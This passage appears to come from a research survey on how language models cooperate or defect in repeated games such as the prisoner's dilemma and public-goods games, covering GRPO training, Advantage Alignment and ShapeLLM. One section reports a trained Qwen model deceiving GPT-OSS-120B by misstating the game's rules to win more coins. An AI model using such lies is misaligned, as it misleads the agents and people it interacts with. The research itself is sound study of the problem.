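| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
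| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less, and o1-mini's outputs often included the explanation that giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. But the two groups also differ in ways other than reasoning. Within o3-mini, contributions were larger at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run.

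Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked Llama-3-70B to think step by step, it went from always cooperating in the named prisoner's dilemma to almost always defecting. The two Qwen models also defected much more, though their behaviour varied between runs. In these older models, at least, reasoning could override the tendency to cooperate.

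### When the record of past moves gets longer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that remembering more rounds often makes cooperation harder for language models, though in principle it shouldn't, since a player can always ignore the older rounds. They had two or three copies of a model play for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds appeared in the prompt from 0 to 80. In the prompt, they asked the agents to maximize long-term reward and told them the game would very probably continue.

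Seven models played four games, and in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, cooperation declined as the models were shown more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw two past rounds, but in only 21% when it saw 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 75% to 4% in the public-goods game, yet it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma whenever it saw any past rounds. Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in three of the four games.

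Cooperation fell mainly because of what the longer history contained, not because the prompt was longer. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, the researchers replaced the 78 oldest with invented records of mutual cooperation. The prompt still covered 80 rounds, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. With a long history, a single defection and the retaliation to it stay in view for many rounds, which makes it harder for the players to return to cooperation.

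Asking for reasoning often made the problem worse. In the game where reasoning lowered its cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of rounds when it reasoned about 80 past rounds and in 100% when it gave only its decision. The content of the reasoning also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public-goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and to at least 96% in three games that weren't part of the training. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

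A co-player's defection can also end cooperation quickly. In the named game, each of the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested always cooperated with the other large models, but ended up close to mutual defection when paired with Llama-3-8B.

The newer models responded to their partners less sensibly. Huynh and colleagues grouped one model with five scripted players that never contributed. The group couldn't reach its target of 120 units because the model had only 40. Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 7.8 units on average, and Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed about 30. The models didn't know that their partners followed a script, so some early contributions could have been attempts to encourage them. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed more than 11 of those units after the target was out of reach.

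### Ordinary training leads to greedy play

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines what models learn from their own payoffs in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as above, but without its name and with the actions labelled A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players can see all the values, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. The players propose how much of each kind to take. If their proposals exceed the supply, they get shares in proportion to what they asked for.

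The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other player values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. Afterwards they see each other's hands and proposals, so they can detect a lie and respond to it in later rounds.

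If both players ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand instead asks for none, that player loses 5, the other's payoff rises from 50 to 100, and the average rises to 50. The gain is ten times the loss, compared with twice the loss in the running example of the donation game, so Trust-and-Split is a mild dilemma.

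The researchers first trained models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models. The learner plays several games from the same starting conditions, compares its return in each with the average of the others, and makes the choices from better-than-average games more likely. Each agent played against a copy of itself and learned only from its own reward, so this is a form of independent learning.

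Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands truthfully but then asked for all the coins.

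These small models therefore lost their cooperative habits under training, even where cooperation brought a large benefit. Earlier researchers found the same with small networks.

### How a small model exploited a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and its reasoning dealt with the arithmetic but did not check for deception.

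The same happened with GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that experiment only once. Both fixed models ran at low reasoning effort and might have noticed such a simple lie at a higher setting. They also couldn't learn from one game to the next, while the learner could practise against them for as long as it needed.

### Advantage Alignment with language models

To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that rewards or punishes a co-player according to how recent play has gone. They combined it with GRPO's comparison between similar games. In half of the training games, the agent played an earlier version of itself, which exposed it to more varied co-players.

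The researchers trained the same Qwen model eight times in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents generally cooperated with each other and with opponents that always cooperated, and they lost only the first round to those that always defected. The table lists average payoffs per round for the other games, in the same order as the agents' names. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, both were models trained with GRPO, the cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards and the greedy agents on only their own rewards.

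| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment agents earned much more when paired with each other than greedy agents did, and lost little to greedy agents. They also took more than an equal share from cooperators, because the method is not designed to be fair.

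The greedy agents in the table couldn't change, so the researchers also trained a new self-interested learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The learner came to cooperate because it couldn't earn more by being greedy. Lerer and Peysakhovich had found the same with a fixed reciprocator and small networks. One language model can therefore lead another to cooperate, even if the second learns only from its own reward.

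As with small networks, training requires the co-player's rewards, but the finished agent sees only its own observations during play.

Without the shaping term, every run ended in greedy play, even with earlier versions of the agent as co-players. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

Advantage Alignment didn't always work, either. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The table's average of 41.6 includes them, so the other six must have averaged about 46. All the successful results came from Qwen2.5 models. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B, all three runs failed and the model produced malformed answers. Piche and colleagues have released their code, which should make these results easier to check than the small-network results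 that Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted Shaper to language models as ShapeLLM. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and had it answer with a single word or letter. The self-interested learner saw the last round and updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far, and updated only after five episodes, so its training reflected how the learner changed.

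The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two self-interested learners | Shaper, learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, modified for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

The shaper exploited the learner in the first three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated almost all the time while the shaper defected, which pays the defector 4 per round. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least 1. Starting out cooperative did not protect learners, as those that initially cooperated about 75% of the time ended with 0.01 per round and those that started at about 25% ended with 0.07.

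More information alone didn't explain the shaper's success in the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers gave one of two self-interested learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, they still ended up defecting against each other.

Cooperation rose in the last two games. In the stag hunt, self-interested learners settled on the worse equilibrium in 90% of runs, but a shaper brought the pair to the better one, which was also best for the shaper. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. All runs then ended in mutual cooperation.

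### One different model among self-interested ones

None of these studies trains a single language model with a fairness objective alongside self-interested ones. The modified prisoner's dilemma in ShapeLLM comes closest, since only the shaper's reward changed and its partner still learned from its own payoff. The shaper got 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting its partner, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating while its partner defected. It therefore had reason to seek mutual cooperation and avoid being exploited, but its reward didn't penalize inequality.

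Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. The shaper would then get 4 for cooperating alone and only 2 for mutual defection. They report that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. McAvoy and colleagues' learner that pursued only efficiency and the cooperators that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of rewards had the same weakness.

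Experiments with prompted models show that one unusually generous player can help a group reach its target without any training. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Qwen3-235B agents almost never reached the target, because most stopped contributing in the last round. When Grok 4.20 replaced one of them, the group succeeded in most games because Grok made up the shortfall at its own expense. When the other players were Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.6 Luna, adding more Grok agents led them to contribute less. One unreliable player could also harm a group. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games.

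A forgiving agent had similar trouble in Liu and colleagues' three-player public-goods game. It was shown only two past rounds, while its two partners were shown 80, and it kept cooperating more than they did, so it bore more of the cost. With GPT-OSS-20B, the gap in cooperation was 33 percentage points. *SODE* (2026) tests groups of five in which none, two or all of the agents are designed to sustain cooperation, but never just one.
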